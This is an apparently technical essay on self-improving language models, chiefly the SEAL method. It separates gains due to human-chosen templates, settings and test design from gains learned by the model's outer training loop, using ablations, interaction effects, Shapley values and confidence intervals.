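# How much of self-improving language models' gains come from human-designed structure

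## What people fix in advance, what the model learns, and how to tell them apart

A self-improving language model is a system in which a language model helps change itself by writing text for its own further training, choosing how that training runs, or rewriting the software around it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), requires that improvement run in a loop without ongoing human correction and that each round build on earlier ones, but it allows external teacher models, automatic checkers and reward models. A system can therefore meet the survey's definition even if people chose nearly everything about how it improves.

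When a self-improving system's test score rises, some of the gain may come from learned self-modification, meaning the changes to itself that it gets better at making through feedback during the run. Some may come from human-designed structure, meaning everything people fixed before the run began. The final score alone does not show how much each contributed.

### Changing the weights

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input x with a target text y, and training adjusts the weights Φ to

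maximise Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

For each token of the target, the optimiser raises the probability that the model gives to that token after the input and the tokens before it. The formula doesn't depend on whether the target is true or useful. A self-edit, such as those the SEAL system generates, supplies the examples and sometimes the training settings. It doesn't change the human-designed update rule that turns them into new weights.

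Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adapters to reduce both. The method freezes an original weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W = W₀ + BA. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. Because B starts at zero, the adapted model is initially identical to the original. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter adjusts 98,304. Across all 175 billion weights of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. A person usually picks the rank and which matrices receive an adapter, so these choices are part of the human-designed structure even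 when the model writes all the training data.

Reinforcement learning from a score doesn't need target texts. The model produces its own outputs, a scoring function R gives each one a number, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the average of R. The usual update raises the log-probability of each output, as fine-tuning does, but scales the increase by how far the output scored above average, so outputs that scored below average become less likely. The simplest version fine-tunes the model only on its successful outputs. In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, for example, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) ran a question-answering program on training questions, kept the runs that ended in a correct answer, and trained the model on those.

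Learned self-modification is clearest when the model's scored output is itself a self-edit. The outer loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, tests the copy, and uses the test result as the score. Over many rounds, the model can get better at writing training material that improves it.

### Changing the agent scaffold

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The model only turns text into text. The scaffold supplies the input, executes the commands in the output, and ends the run. A scaffold update changes text or code, which engineers can read and reverse, whereas a weight update requires a training run and affects everything the model does. Ren and colleagues also point out that standard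 reinforcement learning assumes a fixed set of actions, which a new tool changes.

Even an agent that edits its own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, leaves much of its setup unchanged. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) formally describes a recommended setup for improving the scaffold, which it calls the "harness". The model's weights stay frozen, and people supply a checker, a token limit and an acceptance gate. The checker, which the agent cannot modify, grades each task 0 or 1. The goal is to find the scaffold with the highest expected grade within the limit on tokens per task. The gate admits a new version only if the changed code runs and does no worse on held-out tasks.

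Across both families of system, the layers that people usually fix are these:

| Layer | What people decide | How it can raise a score without any learning |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The form that self-generated training data must take | A good form draws useful text from an untrained model |
| Tools | Search, file editing, code execution | A new tool opens tasks that were out of reach |
| Reward | What counts as an improvement, and when to measure it | A well-aimed reward lets selection discard bad changes |
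| Update rule | Training objective, adapter rank, range of learning rates | Good settings extract more from the same data |
| Search procedure | How many candidates to try and which to keep | The best of many tries beats a single try |
| Test set | Which tasks to grade, and whether they also guide selection | Choosing and grading on the same tasks inflates the result |

"Scaffolding" in the broad sense means all six rows, including the reward and the test set as well as any agent code. "Human-designed structure" is the less ambiguous name for the whole list. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an experiment on agents that choose training data, the same model produced only plans under a weak scaffold but valid data policies under a strong one. An open instruction tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a detailed pipeline with examples tests whether it can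 carry out and adapt a method that somebody supplied. An agent can therefore score higher under the pipeline while acting less autonomously.

### Gains that can pass for learning

An ablation removes or freezes one part of a system and measures the change in its score. The obvious ablation here, switching off the learning, can mislead because it often removes other things too.

The base model may already have been able to do the tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds around one base model on a set of software issues. The strongest human-designed scaffold solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but only 52 issues were solved by all five. The model could therefore solve 37 issues that the best human design missed. That count is probably a little high, since using five scaffolds gives the model five attempts at each issue, and some of the 37 will be luck. *Scaffold Effects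 on GAIA* (2026) cites earlier work that found a larger gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, when little effort went into eliciting its abilities, and 62.2% when much more did. To isolate existing ability, researchers can run the unmodified model with the same template and tools as the final system, and with prompts tuned as carefully. If the system rewrites its own scaffold, the fair comparison is a strong hand-written scaffold around the same model.

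Extra compute is another source of gains. A self-improvement run generates and tests many candidates and keeps the good ones. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. If a checker picks out the success, this looks like a large improvement even though the model has learned nothing. To control for this, researchers can give the starting system the same checker and the same number of model calls, and have it sample repeatedly. The fixed-improver control is stricter. It keeps the whole search but has the first version of the improver (the component that proposes and makes changes) make every change. Any advantage the full system has over this control comes from getting better at improving.

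A model that trains on its own notes about a passage also sees the same facts many times in different words, and this repetition alone may be enough to store them in the weights. The control trains the model for the same number of steps on notes that it wrote about the same passages, using the same template, before any outer-loop training. A further run on plain copies of the passages shows how much the notes add.

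Soylu and colleagues did not run that control, but the closest test they ran was repeating single steps. A second round of fine-tuning raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 22.9% to 24.0% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia pages to answer. On school arithmetic, a second round lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 75.1% to 44.1%. More training on similar material can do harm as well as good, so a control with fewer rounds than the full system is not a fair comparison and could bias the result in either direction.

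### The two-by-two design

Suppose that researchers can switch one piece of structure on or off (h = 1 or 0) and do the same with learning (l = 1 or 0). Let Y(h, l) be the score. Four runs fill the grid, and the quantities of interest are differences between cells:

- effect of learning without the structure: L₀ = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- effect of learning with the structure: L₁ = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)
- effect of structure without learning: S₀ = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
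- effect of structure with learning: S₁ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)
- interaction: I = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

The interaction, I, equals L₁ − L₀, and also S₁ − S₀. It measures how much each factor changes the value of the other, and the total gain is L₀ + S₀ + I. The interaction belongs to neither factor, so which one gets credit for it depends on the order in which we add them. If we add the structure first, we credit S₀ to the structure and L₀ + I to learning. If we add learning first, we credit I to the structure instead.

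Soylu and colleagues report all four cells. For Mistral-7B on HotPotQA, the plain program scored 17.2%, optimised prompts alone 33.8%, fine-tuning alone 22.9%, and prompts followed by fine-tuning 36.3%. An automatic search chose those prompts, so they only stand in for structure that a person would design, but the same calculation applies. The total gain is 19.1 points, which is 3.2 less than the sum of the two separate gains, so the interaction is −3.2.

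| Order of accounting | Credit to prompts | Credit to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts first | 16.6 points (87%) | 2.5 points (13%) |
| Fine-tuning first | 13.4 points (70%) | 5.7 points (30%) |
| Average of the two | 15.0 points (79%) | 4.1 points (21%) |

The share of the gain credited to learning more than doubles when the gain is accounted for differently. Separately, the order of training affects the system's performance. When Soylu and colleagues fine-tuned first and optimised the prompts afterwards, the combined system reached 33.0%, slightly below optimising the prompts alone.

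Interactions can also be positive and much larger. In *Humains-Junior*, a company's paper on its own product, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) combined a short reasoning scaffold with fine-tuning that taught a small model to follow it. On 500 questions about supplied documents, the scaffold alone had no significant effect and fine-tuning alone added little, but together they added 17.7 points. So if we measure the gain from adding each part in turn, we attribute nearly all of it to whichever part we add second.

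The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. It gives each part its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could arrive. For part i among n parts, with V(S) the score of the set S,

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ over orders [V(parts before i, plus i) − V(parts before i)].

With two parts, the rule gives L₀ + I/2 to learning and S₀ + I/2 to structure. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to the same problem in financial forecasting, where replacing inputs one at a time gives each input a credit that depends on the order of replacement. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) explains that redundant parts split the value they duplicate, and complementary parts share the gain they produce only in combination. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists the four axioms that only this rule satisfies together: the credits add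 up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes the score gets none, and credits add when games are combined.

The even split comes from the Shapley rule and is not a fact about the system. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, object that the rule treats contributors as interchangeable, which is doubtful when one depends on another. The objection applies here because people build the structure before any learning starts, and learning requires an update rule and some feedback. The cell Y(0,1) therefore exists only if h = 0 means a weaker structure, such as a bare template in place of an elaborate one. L₁ is the better measure for a reader who wants to know what learning adds to a finished design. The Shapley value suits a reader who has no reason to count either structure or learning first. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*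 (2026), which swaps models and scaffolds on a test of reproducing published research, concludes that the two effects are "not cleanly separable", since the scaffold limits the available routes to a solution and the model determines how well the agent uses them.

With more than two parts, the usual one-at-a-time ablation can give a misleading estimate of each part's effect. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts around a small model. On 100 arithmetic problems, the full set scored 24%, and removing the planning instruction raised the score to 42%. An ablation would therefore show planning lowering the score by 18 points, but averaged over all orders of adding the parts, it lowered the score by 5.7. The drawback of testing every combination is that each further part doubles the number of runs. Liu's runs involved no training, whereas a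 grid over six layers of a self-improving system would take 64 complete self-improvement runs.

### How much a hundred tasks can show

Many of the ablations on self-improving systems rest on about a hundred tasks. A success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas:

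SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n), and 95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × SE.

If researchers repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. At p = 50% and n = 100, the standard error is 5 points, so the interval runs from roughly 40% to 60%.

Differences between scores are noisier than the scores themselves. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B²), so the margin for two such scores is about 14 points either way, more than a 10-point gain. Miller recommends running both systems on the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task. If the two sets of results correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to about 10 points. The interaction combines four scores, and with four independent samples of 100 its margin is nearly 20 points. The Soylu interaction of −3.2, from 1,500 test questions, has a margin of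 about 4.5 points if the cells are treated as independent, so its sign is uncertain. Liu's 18-point planning gap is larger than its margin of about 13 points.

The formula also gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals at n = 100 contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The formula breaks down at the extremes, giving an interval of zero width for a system that fails all 100 tasks. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would run from 0 to 3.7%.

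Related tasks weaken the evidence further, because a system that solves one variant of a problem tends to solve the others. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), scores on sets of 100 arithmetic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Software tasks from the same repository resemble each other much less, but drawing 40 tasks from just two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

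Testing on more tasks does not show how much results vary between runs. Liu's agent with tools alone scored 0.284 on HotPotQA (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one random seed and averaged 0.233 over ten. A self-improvement run involves far more random choices, and each one can affect the later rounds. Researchers who run a method only once therefore have a sample of one for judging it, however many tasks they grade it on.

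## SEAL: a model trained to write its own fine-tuning data

SEAL trains a language model to write better fine-tuning data for itself. Its outer loop rewards the model only for doing this, so the gain from that loop is a fairly pure measure of learned self-modification. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). In their main result, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about passages the model had been trained on but could no longer see. That 13.5-point gain combines the effects of the outer loop and a human-written prompt. An appendix to the paper contains the runs needed to separate the two.

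### One round of training

Each training example is a pair (C, τ). C is the context, for instance a paragraph from an encyclopedia, and τ is the test that goes with it, for instance five questions with reference answers. The outer loop works as follows:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads C and writes a self-edit SE. If the passage gives 1790 as the date of a town's lighthouse and 1820 as the date of its harbour, the self-edit might include the line "The lighthouse is older than the harbour."
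2. The loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, which gives new weights θ′ = SFT(θ, SE). SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the update rule.
3. The copy answers the questions in τ without access to C.
4. The loop converts the copy's accuracy into a reward r and discards the copy.
5. Once it has rewards for many self-edits, the loop fine-tunes the original model on the ones that earned a reward, so that the model writes more like them.

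The quantity to minimise is

ℒ(θ) = −E over (C, τ) [ E over SE ∼ P_θ(· | C) [ r(SE, τ, θ) ] ],

which is minus the average reward, taken over the contexts in the data set and over the self-edits that the model would write for each. The reward is binary:

r(SE, τ, θ) = 1 if fine-tuning on SE raises the model's score on τ, and 0 otherwise.

The reward depends on the model's weights θ because the same notes can help one model and do nothing for another that already knows the facts. A reward measured on an earlier version of the model may be wrong for the current one, so in every round the current model writes new self-edits and the loop tests them on copies of that model.

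The optimiser can't differentiate this reward, since a whole fine-tuning run and a set of graded answers lie between the self-edit and the score. Zweiger and colleagues treat r as a constant instead, which gives the estimate

∇ℒ ≈ −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log P_θ(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

for N contexts with M self-edits each. Every term with r = 0 vanishes. What remains is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient on the successful self-edits, up to a constant factor, so the loop needs nothing more elaborate than fine-tuning. This procedure is called ReST-EM. EM refers to expectation-maximisation, a statistical scheme that alternates between two steps. Here the E-step samples self-edits and tests them, and the M-step fine-tunes the model on those that passed. In plainer terms, it is rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. Zweiger and colleagues had also tried PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms,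 but found the training unstable.

For passages, SEAL changes the reward slightly. The model writes five self-edits per passage, the loop tests each one with three random seeds, and only the self-edit with the best average earns the reward. The loop keeps that self-edit even if all five made the model worse. One round covers 50 passages, so it needs 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 fine-tuned copies of the model and takes about six hours on two H100 processors. The model then trains on the 50 winning self-edits in batches of ten and goes through them twice, for a total of ten weight updates. The full run has two rounds, so the model's entire training in writing self-edits consists of 100 examples and about 20 updates.

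People decided the rest. They wrote the template, took the questions from an existing data set, and chose to split the model's output at line breaks so that each line becomes a separate training document. They also searched a grid of 200 combinations of adapter rank and scale, learning rate, batch size and number of passes to use on the copies.

The same model writes the notes and trains on them. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write the notes and be rewarded for a student model's progress. Because they used one model for both roles, the outer loop could raise the score by making the model write better notes or by making it learn more easily from notes. Training the original model on notes written by the trained model would distinguish these effects, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

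### Facts from a passage

The fact-learning experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a large set of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The template was an instruction to "produce a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". For the final test, Zweiger and colleagues took 200 passages that the outer loop had never used, with 974 questions, and had GPT-4.1 grade each answer against the reference. In one version of the test, they trained the model on a single passage, asked it the questions on that passage, and reset it before the next. In the other, they trained it on all 200 passages in one run and then asked it all the questions.

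| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and its own self-edits, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model could answer about a third of the questions from memory, and training on the passage alone hardly changed that. Adding notes that the model wrote to the template, without any outer-loop training, raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Two rounds of the outer loop added another 7.3. Measured from the passage-only score of 33.5%, outer-loop training accounts for 7.3 of the 13.5 points gained, or 54%.

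If each question is treated as an independent trial, a score near 45% on 974 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The outer loop's gain of 7.3 points is well above that margin. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1's notes is within it and is best read as a tie, which is still a respectable result against a much larger model.

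The proportions change when the model is trained on 200 passages at once, using all five self-edits it wrote for each. Notes written before the outer loop added 8.8 points to the passage-only score and the loop added only 2.8, or 24% of the total gain. Those 2.8 points could be chance, since they fall within the margin of error even if the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5, which narrows the margin to about 3.1 points. The evidence is weaker still because about five questions share each passage. Zweiger and colleagues take these results as a sign that the learned way of writing carries over to a setting it was not trained for. The gain is in the direction they claim but is too small to establish this.

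These figures come from the June paper, and those for 200 passages may be out of date because the team published an expanded revision that autumn. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a company blog summary, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's notes in the 200-passage setting. If those numbers come from the revision, as seems likely, both methods improved a great deal and GPT-4.1 moved slightly ahead. The summary has no score for untrained self-edits, so the share of SEAL's newer gain that comes from training is unknown.

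### Five templates, before and after training

Zweiger and colleagues chose the "implications" template because they regarded it as standard in earlier work. In the appendix, they repeated the single-passage experiment with four other templates. Two differ from the original by a word or two, asking for "a long list" or "a very long list" of implications. The "rewrite" template asks the model to restate the passage in a few different ways, one per line, and "self-QA" asks it to turn the passage into questions and answers. They ran two rounds of ReST-EM separately for each template.

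The last three columns below are calculated from the scores. The template's gain is the untrained score minus 33.5, the training gain is the final score minus the untrained score, and the trained share is the training gain divided by the sum of the two gains.

| Template | Untrained | After round 1 | After round 2 | Gain from template | Gain from training | Trained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
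| Implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 6.2 | 7.3 | 54% |
| Implications, long | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 15.8 | 2.5 | 14% |
| Implications, very long | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 11.5 | 7.1 | 38% |
| Rewrite | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% | 15.9 | 6.2 | 28% |
| Self-QA | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% | 3.8 | 11.4 | 75% |

The share of the gain that comes from training ranges from 14% to 75% across the five templates, with the same base model, data, reward and update rule. On average, the untrained gain is 10.6 points and training adds 6.9, which makes the trained share 39%. That average also depends on the choice of templates, and a different five would give a different result. Because the share varies so much, it would be misleading to quote any single figure as "how much SEAL learns".

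The untrained "rewrite" template scores 49.4%, against 47.0% for "implications" after two rounds of training, so changing one sentence in the prompt did at least as well as 1,500 fine-tuning runs. The 2.4-point gap is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that rewriting is better than training on implications. But the headline result did not require an outer loop, since someone who tried "rewrite" first would have matched it without one. To their credit, Zweiger and colleagues ran this comparison and draw attention to it themselves.

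Changing the template also raised the score more than using a stronger model to write the notes. GPT-4.1 reached 46.3% with the "implications" template, while the untrained seven-billion-weight model reached 49.4% with the "rewrite" template. From the same starting score of 39.7%, using GPT-4.1 added 6.6 points, the outer loop added 7.3 and changing the template added 9.7. The paper doesn't give a score for GPT-4.1 with the "rewrite" template, so we don't know whether a stronger writer would keep its advantage there.

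Scores rose after training with every template, but less evenly than the paper claims. Zweiger and colleagues report that ReST-EM improved the score in all cases by roughly 6 to 11 points. Four of the five templates fit that range, but the "long" template gained only 3.1 points after the first round and 2.5 over both rounds. The margin of error is 4.4 points, so the true gain could be zero. The "long" template also started almost level with the best one, so its result helps show what the outer loop adds to a prompt that already works.

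However, training can still help when the template is already good. The "rewrite" template started as high as "long" but gained 6.2 points from training, reaching 55.6%, the best score in the table.

#### The two-by-two for "implications" and "rewrite"

Let h = 0 stand for the "implications" template and h = 1 for "rewrite", and let l = 1 mean two rounds of the outer loop.

| | No outer loop (l = 0) | Two rounds (l = 1) |
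|---|---|---|
| Implications (h = 0) | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Rewrite (h = 1) | 49.4% | 55.6% |

Training adds 7.3 points with the weaker template (L₀) and 6.2 with the stronger one (L₁). Changing from the weaker template to the stronger one adds 9.7 points without training (S₀) and 8.6 with it (S₁). The interaction is 55.6 − 49.4 − 47.0 + 39.7 = −1.1 points. Given the precision of the four scores, its margin of error is about 6 points, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The total gain from the untrained model with the weaker template to the trained model with the stronger one is 15.9 points.

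Because the interaction is so small, it hardly matters whether the template or training is counted first. Training accounts for 6.2 of the 15.9 points (39%) if the template comes first, and 7.3 (46%) if training does. The Shapley value is 42%. The order mattered far more in Soylu and colleagues' experiment. On this pair of templates, human wording contributes somewhat more than learned writing.

This grid starts from a template that is itself human-designed, so it leaves out the first 6.2 points of the gain, from 33.5% to 39.7%. If those points also count as structure, training accounts for between 28% and 33% of the full 22.1-point gain, depending on whether the better template is counted before or after training.

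When "implications, long" replaces "rewrite", training adds 7.3 points under the short template and 2.5 under the long one, an interaction of −4.8. That is still within the margin for four independent samples, and about at its edge if the answers correlate at 0.5. If the interaction is real, asking for a long list and training the model with rewards partly achieve the same thing, so each adds less when the other is already in place.

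### Longer notes as an explanation

That overlap suggests the outer loop may simply have taught the model to write more. Zweiger and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, saying that reinforcement learning appears to have greatly lengthened the response. In their example, self-edits become more detailed from round to round. They tried the "long" and "very long" templates because of this apparent lengthening.

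A longer self-edit can raise the score in two ways. It covers more of the passage, so it is more likely to contain the fact needed to answer a question. It also gives the copy more training. Under the settings chosen for single passages, the copy trains on one line at a time and goes through the whole set ten times, so each extra line adds ten weight updates. A self-edit of five lines gives 50 updates and one of twenty lines gives 200, not counting those from the passage itself. Nobody told the model that length helps, but a loop that keeps the best of five self-edits would tend to favour longer ones.

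The word "long" alone raised the untrained model's score by 9.6 points, more than the whole gain from training under the original template, and training then added little. The 200-passage run shows a similar pattern. The model contributed five self-edits per passage with or without outer-loop training, so the untrained model already had plenty of text, and the advantage of training fell from 7.3 points to 2.8. But this run also used larger batches, fewer passes, and whole self-edits instead of single lines, so the comparison is only suggestive.

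Length doesn't explain the whole table, though. Before training, asking for a "very long" list scored 4.3 points lower than asking for a "long" one, so more text can hurt, perhaps because the model runs out of material and repeats itself or makes things up. Two rounds of training then raised the "very long" template by 7.1 points, to the same level as "long". Even longer notes seem unlikely to explain that gain, so training probably changed their content. Zweiger and colleagues think the model settles on a style that breaks a passage into small, separate facts, which are easier to learn.

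Self-QA, the template with the lowest untrained score, may have gained the most from training because the model learned the required format. Its output must contain numbered question markers, because the training code splits the text at them. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, without the extra training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, so it may often have missed the format at first. Fine-tuning on 50 self-edits that worked would fix this quickly. Fine-tuning the model on one randomly chosen self-edit per passage, instead of the best of five, would take little compute and would show how much of the improvement comes from practice with the format rather than from selection by reward.

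An equal-training control would show whether length explains some of the gain. The untrained model would write several lists per passage until its tokens and updates matched the trained model's. The June paper reports neither that control nor the average length of the self-edits. Until someone runs the control, the 7.3 points are an upper estimate of how much better the trained model's notes are per line.

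A model that discovers through feedback that longer notes work better has still learned something about improving itself. But a person could have supplied much of the same knowledge with one word in the prompt.

It is also unclear whether more training of the same sort would change the balance. Scores for three of the five templates changed by less than a point in the second round, and Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after two rounds for the original template as well. Jyothish Pari, one of the two lead researchers, was more hopeful in VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*. He took the quick early gains as a sign that more compute could bring further ones, and suggested methods beyond ReST-EM, such as GRPO. His team had found GRPO unstable in the June experiments, so using it would take some work.

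### Puzzles and a menu of settings

The second experiment looks much more favourable to learning. It uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has only about a billion weights and had no special training on such puzzles.

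A model this small can't solve ARC puzzles just by looking at the examples, so it needs test-time training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues define this as temporarily updating a model's weights while it is answering, using a loss computed from the input itself. For an ARC puzzle, the input is a handful of example pairs. These are too few to train on, so the code makes more by rotating, flipping, transposing or resizing the grids. If the rule is to fill every closed shape with red, it still holds after a quarter turn, so the rotated pair is also a valid example. The model trains on this enlarged set, answers the puzzle, and returns to its old weights for the next one.

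The human-designed recipe supplies nearly all of the machinery here. Akyürek and colleagues report gains of up to six times on ARC from test-time training, and Zweiger and colleagues say that work used a single configuration for every task. There was no outer loop, and no model chose any settings. The people who wrote the rotation and resizing functions relied on their knowledge that ARC's rules usually still hold after such changes. Five of the eight researchers on that paper also worked on SEAL, and the SEAL experiment uses their functions as its tools.

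In this SEAL experiment, the self-edit is a configuration, whereas in the SQuAD experiment it was free text. The model sees the example pairs, then turns each of four families of data augmentation on or off. It also chooses whether the loss counts all tokens or only those of the answer, and it sets a learning rate and a number of passes over the data. The switches and the choice of loss allow 32 combinations, and the two numbers add a continuous range. The model can't write a new augmentation or alter an existing one, and people fixed the adapter's rank and scale.

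Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on 11 puzzles with a single round of ReST-EM. The model wrote 15 configurations for each puzzle, and the loop kept those that led to a correct answer within 375 training steps. They then tested it on 8 other puzzles with 5 configurations each, for a total of 40 attempts.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no weight update | 0% |
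| Test-time training, settings chosen by the untrained model | 20% |
| Test-time training, settings chosen after the outer loop (SEAL) | 72.5% |
| Test-time training, one human-chosen configuration | 100% |

The method applied to the templates would put the trained share at 52.5 of 72.5 points, or 72%. The rise from 8 to 29 successes in 40 attempts is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of test puzzles alone. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points. But each puzzle has five attempts, and in the worst case, where all five succeed or fail together, the margin grows to about 42 points. That is still less than 52.5, though the formula is unreliable with so few puzzles. So the outer loop did improve the model's choices, but eight puzzles are too few to measure precisely by how much.

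Most ARC tasks are too hard for this model whatever the settings, so Zweiger and colleagues kept only puzzles that it could solve with good test-time training settings. This was a reasonable way to isolate the choice of settings from general puzzle-solving ability. But it means that 72.5% is not an ARC score in the usual sense, and that the 100% in the bottom row shows little more than that the filter worked. The filter also guarantees that good settings exist for every test puzzle.

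The model may therefore have learned one good answer that it gives every time. The same human configuration solves all eight puzzles, so success doesn't require adjusting to each one. Zweiger and colleagues come close to saying this when they defend the small training set. They argue that 11 puzzles are enough to learn "a fixed self-edit" because one configuration served for all tasks in the earlier work.

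The missing control is a single configuration chosen on the training puzzles and used for every test puzzle. One would run 15 candidate configurations on all 11 training puzzles, keep the one that solves the most, and apply it unchanged to the 8 test puzzles. Choosing it would take 165 test-time training runs, the same number as the outer loop used. If this configuration scored 72.5% or more, SEAL would have done no more than an ordinary search over settings and stored the result in a language model. If it scored clearly less, the model would have learned to choose settings to suit each puzzle, which is a more interesting ability. A quicker check would be to swap the trained model's configurations between puzzles and see whether the score drops. The paper reports neither test, so the 52.5-point gain is evidence that the model learned something, but not that it learned to adapt to each puzzle.

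The untrained row measures how well a one-billion-weight model guesses a learning rate from only a description of the form, with no recommended value or range in the prompt. A bad learning rate can ruin a training run even when the other settings are fine, so part of the jump from 20% may come from the model learning what size of number to enter. A default value in the prompt would have given the model that information in advance, and the share of the gain that comes from training would have shrunk, as it did when the prompt changed from "implications" to "long".

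### Forgetting, cost and the need for questions

Zweiger and colleagues name three limits of their own, and all three go back to parts of the design that people fixed.

The most serious limitation for a model that is supposed to go on learning is forgetting. In the single-passage test, every passage starts from the same weights. Zweiger and colleagues also had the model study a series of passages one after another, keeping the changes, and tested it after each update on all the earlier passages. Its scores on those passages fell gradually with further updates, though they did not collapse. The reward counts only the questions on the current passage, so a self-edit that teaches one passage but damages the model's knowledge of ten others gets the same reward as one that does no damage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest a reward that penalises such losses, or update rules that protect old knowledge.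 Either would be a change by people to the fixed part of the system. Pari told VentureBeat, citing other recent work, that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In SEAL, however, the update that stores new facts is supervised fine-tuning, and only the outer loop uses reinforcement learning.

Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model. This limits how much the loop can learn, and is why a run consists of two rounds with 50 passages each. Other reinforcement learning on language models computes its reward much faster, with a single pass through a scoring model or by matching an answer against a pattern. The slow testing may also explain why the templates did so well by comparison, since a person can test a good idea for a prompt in one evaluation, while the loop has to try hundreds of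 self-edits to find the same idea.

The loop also needs a test for every context. SQuAD supplies questions and answers for each passage, and each ARC puzzle includes a grid to predict. After training, the model can write a self-edit for a passage without questions, but it can't be rewarded for it, so the method doesn't extend to ordinary unlabelled text. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view. In the June experiments it didn't, so the crowd workers who wrote SQuAD's questions decided what was worth remembering from each passage. Most of their questions have short factual answers. A loop that rewards those answers will favour notes made of short facts, so the trained model's style may reflect the test as much as any general truth about how language models learn.

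How far these results carry over to other models is unsettled. Pari told VentureBeat that larger models adapted better in the revised paper's experiments, and that the team had not yet tested transfer to entirely new domains or architectures. A higher total score at larger sizes wouldn't show whether the untrained score or the gain from the outer loop had grown. In the single-passage test, GPT-4.1's notes beat the untrained Qwen model's by 6.6 points without any outer loop, so a larger model may just start from a higher untrained score.

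Zweiger and colleagues do not list the template as a limitation, although changing it moved the untrained model's score by up to 12.1 points, more than training did with any of the five templates. They do suggest elsewhere that, with enough compute, a model might discover the best format without guidance from a prompt. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) tested this idea by letting the model write the templates too.

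## Letting the model design the template as well

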